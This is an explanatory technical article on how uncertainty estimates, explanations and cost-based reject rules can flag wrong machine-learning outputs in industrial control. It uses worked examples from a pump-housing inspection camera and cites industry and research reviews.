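# Explainability and uncertainty estimates as a check on AI decisions in industrial control

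## Where AI sits in industrial control and what counts as a defective output

Factories, power plants, chip fabs and cooling plants run on automatic control. Instruments measure a physical process, and a controller compares the measurements with targets and adjusts valves, motors or heaters to reduce the difference. Over the past decade or so, engineers have added machine-learning models to these systems to estimate quantities that take too long to measure, inspect products, diagnose faults and choose settings. Some of the models' outputs are wrong, and a wrong output usually looks just like a right one. For example, a bad estimate of a film's thickness is still a plausible number of nanometres.

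Two types of techniques may help catch such outputs before they do harm. An uncertainty estimate indicates how far off each output might be. An explanation shows which parts of the input the output depended on. Engineers can build either into a monitor, an added check that accepts or flags each model output.

An AI component is a model whose output feeds an industrial control or quality decision. A defective output is one that is wrong or would cause harm if the plant acted on it. The definition includes harm because some outputs are not estimates of anything. For example, a recommended compressor speed has no true value to compare it with, but running at that speed could still damage the compressor.

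### The layers of a plant

The basic unit of a plant's control system is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop in terms of sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of an oven. A controller compares the reading with a target value, called the set-point, and computes a command. An actuator, such as a gas valve, carries out the command, and the sensor measures the result. Usually, an engineer wrote the computation and can read it. A common version adds three terms, based on the current gap between the reading and the set-point, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. A cycle can take anywhere from milliseconds to minutes, and in the fastest loops nobody can intervene between cycles.

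Supervisory control sits above the loops. A supervisory computer collects readings from many local controllers and sends set-points down to them. In a refinery, it might lower the target temperature of one column because the next one is filling up. Operators watch all this on screens and change set-points by hand. They can also switch to manual mode, in which people run the entire process.

Many hazardous processes also have a safety system, with its own sensors, logic and actuators, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a preset threshold. According to NIST, this system is often independent of all other controls, so a failure in those controls does not disable it. The safety system limits the damage an AI component can do, but only when a monitored reading crosses its threshold. For example, a system that monitors only pressure will not respond to a vessel that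 holds the wrong mixture at a safe pressure.

Different types of AI sit at different levels of this stack. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other government bodies, places predictive models in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision. It places large language models mostly in the business networks above, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Some modern controllers run small pre-trained models themselves, for tasks such as detecting anomalies.

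### Five kinds of AI component

A soft sensor, which chip makers call virtual metrology, estimates a quantity that is too slow or expensive to measure directly. *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (Gao, Perathoner and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model at the chemicals company Merck. It predicts the quality of a formulated chemical from its raw-material lots before production starts, so that the plant can choose which lots to combine. An output is defective here when the model predicts a value inside the control limits but the batch turns out to lie outside them. Gao and colleagues rate a prediction as poor when its error exceeds half the width of the control range. If the limits are 40 and 60, a poor prediction is off by more than 10, so a batch predicted at 50 would fall outside them.

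Visual inspection is the easiest kind to picture, and it will serve as the running example. A camera above a conveyor photographs each cast pump housing, and a neural network outputs "pass" or "reject". Its defective outputs are a pass for a cracked housing and a reject for a good one. (The housing with the crack is a bad part. The word "defective" belongs to the network's verdict, since a correct rejection of a bad part is a perfectly sound output.)

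*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Accurate Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Maged, Haridy and Shen, 2024) distinguishes fault detection from diagnosis with the example of a computer-controlled cutting machine. Detection means reporting that the tool is overheating, and diagnosis means finding out whether the cause is the thermostat, the coolant or a clogged nozzle. If the model names the thermostat when the nozzle is clogged, a technician replaces a working part and the tool keeps overheating.

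Other models choose set-points or robot motions. In model predictive control, for example, the controller forecasts the process several steps ahead under different settings and picks the settings with the best forecast. If the forecasting model is learned, small errors in estimating the current state and predicting the next one accumulate. The review *Generative Model Predictive Control in Manufacturing Processes* (2025) warns that forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they look, unless the uncertainty is modelled explicitly. A cooling plant might raise its water temperature because the model forecasts a low afternoon load, then fail to keep the building cool when the load rises. Similarly, a model might choose a robot path that hits a fixture. Models that choose control actions leave the least time for correction. CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control because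 problems can escalate before operators notice them.

Language-model assistants answer operators' questions, summarise alarms and draft procedures. A typical defective output would be a restart procedure written in fluent, confident prose with two steps in the wrong order. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026), a review of 66 papers on heating, ventilation and cooling, notes that repeated runs can produce different outputs or plausible but incorrect reasoning. CISA advises that plants almost certainly should not use such models for safety decisions.

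### Four causes of a defective output

In the camera example, sunlight from a loading door sometimes throws glare across the housing and hides part of the surface. Noisy input like this is common in factories. *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing* (Lee, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy, incomplete and inconsistently formatted data among the most critical obstacles to industrial AI.

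Then the company switches to another foundry, whose castings have a coarser grain. The new photographs are sharp but unlike the training data. Lee and colleagues report that models trained on one machine, line or factory often perform poorly on another. The same problem can arise when the model stays in place. The Merck data cover five years and roughly 1,200 batches. During that time, a raw-material vendor changed production sites, and about 30 percent of the batches reflect that transition.

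The network can also make a confident error on ordinary input. Even when the light is good and the housing comes from the usual foundry, it can pass a hairline crack with a high score, perhaps because the people who labelled the training photographs mistook that sort of crack for a harmless casting mark.

The remaining cause is unusual because the output is right at first. Suppose that workers had already sorted the bad housings onto blue trays before anyone took the training photographs. A network could then identify bad housings almost perfectly by the colour of the tray, but it would start making many errors when the plant bought new trays. Maged and colleagues describe the general problem that a model may reach high accuracy even though it is difficult to know whether it has learned relevant features.

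The glare and the new foundry cause different kinds of uncertainty. Glare causes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the process or the sensors. More training data would not remove it, but a curtain over the loading door would keep the glare out of the photographs. The new foundry's castings cause epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge. A few hundred labelled photographs of these castings could reduce it. A model that outputs only a single value doesn't estimate either kind. *Towards Intrinsically Calibrated Uncertainty Quantification in Industrial Data-Driven Models via Diffusion Sampler* (2026) describes such models as often overconfident and wrong, which is especially dangerous in process control. Some newer work estimates the two kinds separately, including *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems*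 (2025), which uses a group of neural networks for fault diagnosis in simulation and in an industrial case.

An estimate of either kind is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning its stated error rates match the observed ones. Among verdicts with a stated 5 percent chance of error, about 5 in 100 should turn out wrong.

There are two ways to explain a model's output. One is to use an interpretable model, which an engineer can read in full, such as a decision tree with a few branches. The other is to train whatever model performs best and add an explanation afterwards, typically a score for how much each input contributed to the output, called an attribution. For the camera, the scores form a heatmap over the photograph. Maged and colleagues say that explanations added afterwards are more common in fault detection, which they interpret as a preference for performance over interpretability.

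The difficulty is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually drove the output. An interpretable model is its own explanation, but a heatmap is a separate calculation about the model and can be wrong even when the model's output is right. Moosavi, Farajzadeh-Zanjani and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, point out that there is no definitive ground truth to check a heatmap against, because nobody can see the model's internal mechanism. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) goes further, arguing that attributions such as heatmaps guarantee neither a correct account of the model nor agreement with the physics of the plant, so the model itself has to be interpretable. It proposes a hierarchy of simple state-transition models extracted from data, which has been tested on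 about four months of readings from a municipal heat and water system. Moosavi and colleagues, however, hold that more interpretable systems perform less well. A readable rule can also be wrong, and reading it helps only if the engineer can recognise the mistake.

The table sets out what each technique could reveal in principle, if it worked as intended.

| Cause | Uncertainty estimate | Explanation |
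|---|---|---|
| Noisy input | Yes, as aleatoric uncertainty | Seldom; a heatmap may scatter, but not reliably |
| Input unlike the training data | Yes, as epistemic uncertainty | Sometimes, if the evidence falls in an unusual place |
| Confident error on ordinary input | No; the uncertainty is low | Seldom; the evidence may look perfectly sensible |
| Right answer from the wrong evidence | No, as long as the coincidence holds | Yes, if the explanation is faithful |

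Confident errors are difficult for both checks to catch. With the mislabelled crack, the uncertainty is low and the heatmap correctly highlights the crack. Drift, meaning change in the process, equipment or sensors after training, can also cause confident errors. Gao and colleagues distinguish data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the relation between inputs and result changes. For example, a minor process modification can alter how raw-material properties affect product properties while every raw-material reading stays in its usual range. An uncertainty estimate based on how familiar the inputs are would not detect this change. Only information from outside the model, such as a laboratory sample, a gauge reading or a second inspector's judgement, can reveal such an error.

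The blue-tray case is nearly the reverse. The verdicts are correct but depend on the trays, so a test set photographed on the same trays gives an excellent score and does not reveal the fault. Unlike uncertainty estimates, explanations can expose this dependence before the first defective output occurs.

### The monitor and its two errors

A monitor uses an uncertainty estimate, an explanation or both to decide whether to accept an output or flag it. If it flags the output, the plant uses a fallback instead, such as handing over to a conventional controller or taking a physical measurement. For the camera, the fallback might be a person inspecting by eye with a lamp and a magnifier.

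The monitor can make two kinds of mistake. A missed error is a defective output that it accepts, and a false flag is a sound output that it flags. Suppose the camera judges 10,000 housings in a shift and gets 50 wrong, and the monitor flags 200 verdicts, 40 of which are wrong. The monitor has then missed 10 errors and raised 160 false flags. It has caught 80 percent of the defective outputs and flagged only 1.6 percent of the sound ones, but the person with the magnifier finds that the camera was right in four out of five flagged cases.

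That proportion arises because errors are rare, and it gets worse as the AI component improves unless the monitor improves too. CISA therefore tells plant owners to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones. It warns that false alarms add to operators' workload, distract them, and can lead to further human error. A stricter threshold would catch some of the 10 missed errors but raise more false flags.

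### How far industry uses these techniques

Much of the published work is still at the research stage, and there is little evidence from working plants. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) reviewed the monitoring of deployed models in all sectors and found that the most common form of evidence was a claim of production use with no evaluation. These claims came mostly from the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools. Evaluations in a live system were less common.

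The evidence on equipment health is similar. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management* (Braun, Raible and Huber, 2026) reviewed 212 studies of models with physical knowledge built in. Interpretability was among the benefits claimed most often and substantiated least. Almost none of the studies directly targeted performance under genuinely new conditions, such as those a model would face in a new foundry, and none connected its accuracy gains to better maintenance decisions or lower costs.

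Language models are at an earlier stage. Of the 66 heating and cooling papers, 13 had laboratory or pilot evidence, and only four of those were pilots. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026) scored nine manufacturing works that combine language models with teams of learning agents. Eight were at Level 1 on a scale where Level 3 is a physical pilot and Level 4 is production use. The ninth was a pilot with tabletop robots. The same paper cautions that companies may run systems they never publish, so all these counts are a poor measure of how many plants use such systems.

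Researchers also rarely check whether explanation methods help people understand a model. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) searched 18,254 papers from all fields and found that 128, or 0.7 percent, included some form of human evaluation. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) reports that the usual practice in visual inspection is to train a powerful model and attach a heatmap without defending the heatmap's faithfulness. Even a faithful attribution may be of little use on the shop floor. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey, finds that standard methods produce scores that data scientists can interpret but operators can rarely act on.

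CISA recommends that operators ask for AI outputs to come with clear documentation of how the system reached them. In the same document, CISA calls it "an open question" whether explanation techniques would be adequate for industrial plants.

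## Deciding which errors to catch and what the plant does instead

A monitor is useful only if the plant has a better option than acting on a flagged output. Before choosing a technique, engineers therefore have to work out which wrong outputs would cause harm, how much time there is to respond, and how the plant can run without the AI component. The answers determine how likely an error must be to justify flagging an output.

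### Which errors matter, and how fast

Often an error is dangerous in only one direction. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) simulated a controller that keeps a safe distance between two vehicles in a convoy. A learned model estimates how much grip the road gives the front vehicle. If the estimate is too low, the front vehicle can brake harder than the controller assumes, so the rear vehicle follows too closely. If it is too high, the gap is only wider than necessary. The monitor therefore needs only the probability that the estimate is too low. Similarly, passing a cracked pump housing at inspection could lead to a burst pump, while rejecting a good one wastes a casting.

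For numeric outputs, engineers also have to decide how large an error must be to count. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of models that can decline to answer, defines a tolerance below which an error doesn't matter. For example, if a chip works equally well with a film 3 nanometres too thick, flagging errors of 2 nanometres wastes measurements.

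The acceptable risk can also change with the situation. In the convoy simulation, the limit was a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous estimate while a driver supervised, and 1 in a million otherwise. A cooling plant might likewise accept a less certain set-point on a mild night than in a heatwave.

The plant's options for handling a flagged output depend on how much time it has. The conveyor can divert a flagged housing to a side table, where it can wait an hour for an inspector. When a temperature estimate is flagged in a loop that updates every second, the plant needs a replacement within that second, which is too fast for a person to provide. The Merck model leaves the most time because it runs before production starts.

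### Fallbacks and their costs

| Fallback | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last accepted value | Little at first, but the value goes stale | The process is changing quickly, or the flags continue |
| Use a conventional controller or a cautious default value | Lower efficiency and wider safety margins | The conditions are outside those the controller was tuned for |
| Measure physically | Laboratory or gauge time, and product that waits | The process moves faster than the measurement |
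| Send the output to a person | Wages and delay | Flags arrive faster than people can review them |
| Stop the process | Lost production and scrap | Stopping or restarting is itself hazardous |

Holding a value and switching controllers are usually the only options fast enough for a control loop, provided that the switch does not jolt the process. In the simulated convoy, more cautious assumptions required longer gaps between vehicles. When the controller always assumed the best possible grip for the front vehicle, which is the worst case for the one behind, the average gap had to be 14.67 metres. Using that assumption only when the estimate was too uncertain reduced the gap to 12.65 metres. The best method, which chose a safe value from the whole range of likely ones and adjusted the limit to the situation, needed 10.36 metres. These figures depend on assumed weather and model accuracy,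 and on a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. With a reaction time of 0.8 seconds, the best method shortened the gap by only about 13 percent, compared with 29 percent at 0.1 seconds.

The plant can also pass the doubtful case to a more powerful model, as *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) notes. This takes few resources, but a larger network trained on the same mislabelled cracks may make the same mistake.

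Manual fallbacks get worse if nobody practises them. CISA warns that relying heavily on AI can erode the skills staff need when it fails, and suggests training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings or their own senses. A manual fallback therefore requires regular practice, even in months when the monitor flags nothing.

Stopping is usually the safest choice for a conveyor, but in a chemical plant a stop leads to a restart. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) describes startups and shutdowns as significantly more hazardous than normal operation. It cites an industry finding that incidents occur five times more often during startup, although that figure comes from a 1995 guideline based on even older data. Startup also tends to remove automatic protection because many automatic systems are under manual control at that stage, according to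 CSB (2005). Among the 38 significant incidents the agency had investigated since 1998, three catastrophic ones happened while workers were starting up continuous equipment, killing 22 people and injuring more than 170.

Even a stopped process can be dangerous. In 2002, a distillation column in Pascagoula, Mississippi, exploded five weeks after its shutdown. Operators thought it was isolated, but steam was leaking through manual valves and heating 1,200 gallons of a chemical left inside. For processes like this, a monitor that shuts them down at every flag could add more danger than it removes. It makes more sense to try a milder fallback first and leave emergency stops to the independent safety system.

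### Chow's rule

Once the plant has a fallback and a rough idea of its cost, there is a simple rule for when to use it. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong, *R* the cost of reviewing it, and *E* the cost of an error that nobody reviews. Accepting the output costs *p* × *E* on average. Flagging it costs *R*, if we assume that the review always finds and corrects the error. Flagging is therefore cheaper when *p* × *E* is greater than *R*, or

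*p* > *R* / *E*.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow analysed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose it costs $2 for a person to inspect a housing and $200 to deal with a cracked one that reaches a customer. The threshold is then a 2/200, or 1 percent, chance of error. A verdict that is 99.5 percent likely to be right goes through, and one that is 98 percent likely to be right goes to the inspector.

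The threshold also depends on how often the reviewer is wrong. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, add the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes to the cost of a review. If the inspector is wrong about 2 percent of housings and, for simplicity, every mistake costs $200, each review costs $2 plus $4 in expected mistakes. The threshold then triples to 3 percent. If a verdict's chance of being wrong is below that level, sending it to the inspector costs more on average than accepting it.

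The two kinds of camera error also need different thresholds. If wrongly scrapping a good housing costs only $10, the threshold for a "reject" verdict is 2/10, or 20 percent. The plant should then review a "pass" with a 2 percent chance of error and act on a "reject" with a 15 percent chance. Review costs can also differ by case. An inspection might cost more at night, for example, when the plant has to call someone in. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule in a form that allows for such differences.

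The rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold the probability lies on, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. With a threshold of 1 percent, mistaking a 5 percent chance of error for 50 percent does not change the decision, but mistaking 0.5 percent for 2 percent does. Probabilities this small are difficult to verify because so few outputs are wrong that checking them takes many outputs. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class as a partial remedy. A calibrated estimate is the better remedy, but it takes some work to obtain.

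### When errors become rarer

Many monitors do not output a trustworthy probability. They flag any output whose score exceeds a fixed threshold, and engineers describe them by the share of errors they catch and the share of sound outputs they flag. Suppose the camera again gets 50 of 10,000 housings wrong, this time in a day, but has a stricter monitor that catches 90 percent of the wrong verdicts and flags 5 percent of the sound ones. The monitor flags 45 wrong verdicts and about 498 of the 9,950 sound ones. The inspector receives about 540 housings and finds a wrong verdict on one in twelve.

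Now suppose a better network makes only 5 errors a day, while the monitor's two rates stay the same. The table compares the two cases, assuming each review costs $2 and each missed error costs $200.

| | 50 errors a day | 5 errors a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | about 540 | about 500 |
| Flags that are real | 45 (8.3%) | 4.5 (0.9%) |
| Missed errors | 5 | 0.5 |
| Daily cost with the monitor | about $2,090 | about $1,110 |
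| Daily cost without the monitor | $10,000 | $1,000 |

The inspector's workload has hardly changed, but the monitor now costs more than it saves. Under Chow's rule, a review pays for itself only if at least 1 percent of the flagged verdicts are wrong, and now only 0.9 percent are. Singh and colleagues derive a break-even price for reviews by dividing the error costs avoided by the share of cases referred to people. If we apply the same idea here, a review was worth up to about $16.60 before the improvement and is worth about $1.80 now.

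The engineer should therefore reset the monitor whenever the AI component improves. If the probabilities were accurate, much of this resetting would happen automatically, because a better network would produce fewer verdicts with more than a 1 percent chance of error.

Staffing also limits how many outputs a plant can flag for review. Singh and colleagues model the reviewers as a queue, which grows without bound if cases arrive faster than people can clear them. If each inspection takes two minutes, 540 flags a day would take 18 hours, so two inspectors on eight-hour shifts would fall further behind every day. Chow's rule doesn't account for this because it treats each output separately.

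### The risk-coverage curve

The costs are sometimes impossible to compare, for instance when an error could injure someone and a review takes ten minutes. The plant can then set a target instead. It can limit the error rate among accepted outputs, which researchers call the risk, or require a minimum share of outputs to be accepted, which they call the coverage. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that both targets lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. In each case, the best policy is to flag the outputs with the highest expected loss, and only the cut-off differs. (Outputs that fall exactly on the cut-off may need a random choice.)

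The risk-coverage curve shows what each cut-off would achieve. To draw it, an engineer sorts the outputs on a test set with known answers from least to most uncertain. She accepts them one at a time, each time plotting the error rate among the accepted outputs (the risk) against the share accepted (the coverage). The curve for the original camera ends at 100 percent coverage and a risk of 0.5 percent. The monitor with 540 flags a day gives another point, at about 95 percent coverage and a risk of 0.05 percent.

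If the uncertainty estimate is useful, the curve stays low for most of its length and rises towards the end, where the doubtful outputs are. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a paper on identifying molecules, explains that flagging outputs at random would produce a flat line at the overall error rate. It also compares uncertainty estimates by the coverage they allow at a given risk. This measure is practical for a plant too, because the fallback has to handle the outputs left uncovered.

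A related curve shows when to stop adding reviews. It plots the share of all outputs that are wrong and accepted against the share flagged. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts Chow's result that the curve's steepness at any point equals the threshold used there. At a threshold of 1 percent, flagging 100 more housings removes about one error. Those reviews cost $200, the same as the error, so lowering the threshold further loses money.

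Researchers often summarise the risk-coverage curve by the area under it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that risk among accepted outputs should not be added up across thresholds this way. The area also gives weight to thresholds a plant would never use, such as one that sends 80 percent of housings to the inspector.

Hendrickx and colleagues note that the test set used to draw the curve must contain the kinds of cases that the monitor is supposed to refuse. If every photograph in the set shows castings from the old foundry, the curve doesn't measure how the monitor performs on castings from the new one.

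### Signs of a badly chosen target

When a confidence threshold is too strict, reviewers check many decisions and find almost no errors. In *RobustDefect-LLM*, Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya (2026) tested a network that sorts photographs of steel surfaces into six types of defect. It made 2 errors in 270 images. Their prototype sent every image with a confidence score below 0.90 to a person, which meant 237 of the 270, or 88 percent. Both errors were among the 14 images that scored below 0.60, so the other 223 reviews would have found no errors.

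The 0.90 cut-off was a cautious value chosen during development, without a systematic search. The scores were also poorly calibrated. Images that scored between 0.60 and 0.90 had an average confidence of about 80 percent, but the network classified all of them correctly. On this test, a cut-off of 0.60 would have rejected far fewer correct images without accepting any errors, but adopting it based on only two errors would be risky. The evidence for the 0.90 cut-off is also weak. It accepted only 33 images, and although all were classified correctly, the 95 percent confidence interval still includes error rates above 10 percent.

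A target that ignores the cost of review encourages this kind of excess. *Beyond Balanced Accuracy* (2026), a study of drone inspection of power lines, warns that if refusals are free, a model can keep lowering its apparent risk by refusing more cases. In Singh and colleagues' tests across 15 datasets, one method referred 72 percent of cases to people at an average cost of 0.021 per case, on a scale where a missed positive costs 10. That is possible only if a review costs almost nothing. At a more realistic review cost of 0.5, the method still saves money, but much less: they report an average cost of 0.313, compared with 0.510 for a tuned threshold without reviews.

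Averages can also hide the opposite problem. The same benchmark includes sensor data from Scania trucks, in which 1.7 percent of the records are failures of the air-pressure system. The researchers used a method that outputs a set of possible answers and aims for 90 percent of the sets to contain the right one. It met this target overall, but with one type of model the sets contained the right answer for only 0.8 percent of the failures. Because failures were rare, missing nearly all of them barely affected the average. Setting the target separately for failures and healthy trucks raised the figure for failures to 89.8 percent. However, the resulting policy sent 34 percent of cases to technicians, a workload that was not apparent under the original target.

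A threshold that is too loose is harder to notice from inside the plant because the queue is short, most flags are real, and the inspectors have no reason to complain. The missed errors appear later as customer returns or damaged equipment, unless someone rechecks a random sample of accepted outputs. Even rechecking finds errors slowly. If 5 of about 9,460 accepted verdicts a day are wrong, a plant that rechecks 100 a day would find one error roughly every 19 days.

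## Estimating how uncertain each output is

Chow's rule needs a probability of error for each output, and few models supply one that an engineer can trust. However, a model can supply a raw score that rises as the output becomes more doubtful. This score is enough to rank outputs for a risk-coverage curve, and engineers can later turn it into an error rate by comparing it with known answers. Methods for computing this score differ in which doubtful outputs they rank highly and in how much computing they need.

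### Scores from a single network

A classifier comes with a score at no extra cost. The last layer of the camera's network computes a number *z* for each verdict, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1:

*p*(pass) = exp(*z*(pass)) / [exp(*z*(pass)) + exp(*z*(reject))]

If *z* is 3 for "pass" and 0 for "reject", the share for "pass" is 95 percent. A monitor that flags verdicts with a low top share tends to catch borderline cases, such as a scratch that looks half like a crack. It often misses unfamiliar input, because the shares add up to 1 whatever the camera photographs. If a worker dropped a glove on the conveyor, the network might still give "pass" or "reject" a high share. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a survey of these methods, describes overconfidence far from the training data as a known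 weakness of standard networks.

A model that estimates a quantity needs a second output for the score, usually a variance. Training then minimises

(*y* − *μ*)² / *σ*² + log *σ*²,

where *y* is the measured value, *μ* the estimate and *σ*² the predicted variance. Too small a variance inflates the first term and too large a variance inflates the second, so the loss is lowest when the variance matches the actual errors. This works for sensor noise that resembles the noise in the training data. It gives no guidance in regions where the model has no data.

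Evidential networks are meant to cover both situations in a single pass. They output an amount of evidence for each class, and the uncertainty is *K* / (*K* + total evidence), where *K* is the number of classes. Suppose the camera's network outputs 9 units of evidence for "pass" and 9 for "reject". Both verdicts get equal probability, but the uncertainty is only 2/20, or 0.1, which suggests a familiar type of housing that is hard to judge. With half a unit for each verdict, the probabilities are still equal, but the uncertainty rises to 2/3, which suggests an unfamiliar type.

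The training data do not determine how much evidence an evidential model assigns to its output. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a result that evidential models with different estimates of epistemic uncertainty can reach the same training loss. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, these networks also tend to be overconfident on very unfamiliar inputs, unless training includes examples of such inputs or the model estimates how common each input is. Plants rarely have a collection of such examples, so Kafunah (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware fault diagnosis for safety-related industrial systems*, generated artificial ones from industrial process data to train fault-diagnosis models.

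Another approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data, usually by comparing the features the network computes internally. *Physics-Informed Graph Learning with Uncertainty Awareness for Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2026) does this for faults in bearings, the parts that let a shaft turn smoothly. It measures an input's distance to the nearest and second-nearest known fault types. If the first distance is more than 0.3 times the second, or more than three standard deviations of the nearest type, the model outputs "unknown". For example, it would output "unknown" for distances of 4 and 10, because 4 is more than 0.3 times 10.

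Distance scores need only one pass through the network, and Gillis and Trappenberg judge that the best of them detect unfamiliar inputs as well as methods that need far more computation. However, the results are sensitive to the network's design and training. If the features extracted from the camera images don't capture the grain of the metal, castings from the new foundry will look close to the old ones. Distance scores also can't identify the network's errors on housings that look familiar.

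### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process estimates a quantity from similar cases that the plant has already measured. An engineer chooses a function, called the kernel, that gives the similarity between any two inputs. The variance of an estimate at a new input *x* is

*k*(*x*, *x*) − **k**ᵀ (**K** + *s*²**I**)⁻¹ **k**,

where **k** lists the similarities between *x* and the measured inputs, **K** lists the similarities among the measured inputs, and *s*² is the measurement noise. The estimate starts with the variance it would have without any data, and each similar measurement reduces it.

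Suppose the plant has one noise-free measurement, taken at 200 °C, and the model uses a common type of kernel in which similarity fades over about 10 degrees. The variance is zero at 200 °C, 63 percent of its maximum at 210 °C, and 98 percent at 220 °C. The variance therefore rises quickly when a process moves into untried settings.

The variance formula does not use the measured results, so if a process change makes new measurements at 200 °C contradict the old one, the variance there stays low until someone refits the kernel. The method is also limited by the computation needed for fitting, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) recommends plain Gaussian processes for smooth problems with up to 10 or 20 inputs. A soft sensor with a dozen readings falls within that range, but raw photographs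 have far too many inputs.

The method is most attractive when data are scarce. For *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain*, Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues (2026) had records from only about 14 production runs of a light-sensitive chip. They wanted to predict how strongly a chip would amplify its signal before spending months making it. Their Gaussian process sorts its predictions into tiers according to how far the engineer should trust each one.

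### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout turns one network into many slightly different ones. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step to stop it from memorising the data. To get an uncertainty score, the engineer leaves dropout on during operation, runs the same input perhaps ten times, and measures how much the outputs vary. This requires no extra computation during training, but each output takes about ten times as much. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the thinned networks are all variations on one solution, so they tend to agree too much on unfamiliar inputs.

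A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often five, trained separately from different random starting points. The networks tend to fit the training data about equally well but give different outputs elsewhere. Training and running five networks takes about five times as much computation as a single network.

For numeric outputs, the total variance is the average of the networks' own variances plus the variance of their estimates. Suppose three networks estimate a film's thickness at 100, 101 and 105 nanometres, with variances of 1, 1 and 4. The average variance is 2, which is the aleatoric part. The estimates differ from their mean of 102 by 2, 1 and 3, so their variance is (4 + 1 + 9)/3, or about 4.7, which is the epistemic part. The total is about 6.7, so the standard deviation is about 2.6 nanometres.

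Gillis and Trappenberg call ensembles the de facto gold standard, although they note that the advantage narrows once single networks are well calibrated. Engineering comparisons mostly agree. In *Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025), an exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates and an ensemble the second best, ahead of dropout. But *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) questions whether ensembles should be the default for smooth problems with few inputs. Its ten-network ensemble predicted the bending of a car bumper more accurately, but a version of dropout that learns its own switch-off rates produced uncertainty bands that covered the true result in all five test simulations. Coverage on five cases is a test of average fit, and wide bands can cover every result without showing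 which predictions are bad.

### Splitting the score into aleatoric and epistemic parts

For a classifier, the usual split relies on entropy, which measures how evenly a prediction is spread over the classes:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

Entropy measures how uncertain a verdict is, with 0 bits for a certain verdict and 1 bit for a 50–50 one. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual networks' predictions. The epistemic part, called the mutual information, is the total minus the aleatoric part. It measures how much the prediction depends on which network made it.

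The table works this out for four networks that judge three housings from the running example.

| Housing | Chance of a crack, by network | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare hides the surface | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Casting from the new foundry | 1%, 1%, 99%, 99% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Hairline crack, mislabelled in training | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

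In the glare case, every network has low confidence. On the casting from the new foundry, each network has high confidence, but their verdicts differ. The mislabelled crack gets the same low uncertainty score as thousands of correct verdicts.

Real predictions seldom separate this neatly. Suppose two networks put the chance of a crack at 35 percent and two at 65 percent. The pairs disagree about whether a crack is likely, but the epistemic part, measured by mutual information, is only 0.07 bits of the 1 bit of total uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists theoretical objections to mutual information, including that it is not highest under complete ignorance, and argues for a split based on variances. In this example, that split only raises the epistemic share from 7 to 9 percent. The paper also cites evidence that existing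 estimators of epistemic uncertainty become almost random when the data are noisy, as factory data often are.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) found that the aleatoric and epistemic parts are mathematically linked when networks are confident. Suppose one network is certain that a housing is sound and another gives a 10 percent chance of a crack. The aleatoric part is 0.23 bits and the epistemic part only 0.05, even though one network has no doubt. With *N* networks, the effect occurs when the aleatoric part is below 1/*N* bits, so adding networks shrinks the range in which it occurs. Larger networks are more confident and so are affected more often. In tests on standard image datasets, the epistemic share fell to about 20 percent of the total for the largest networks. Those networks were better at detecting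 unfamiliar images, so the smaller share did not make the score useless, but a threshold on the epistemic part needs resetting when the plant installs a larger network.

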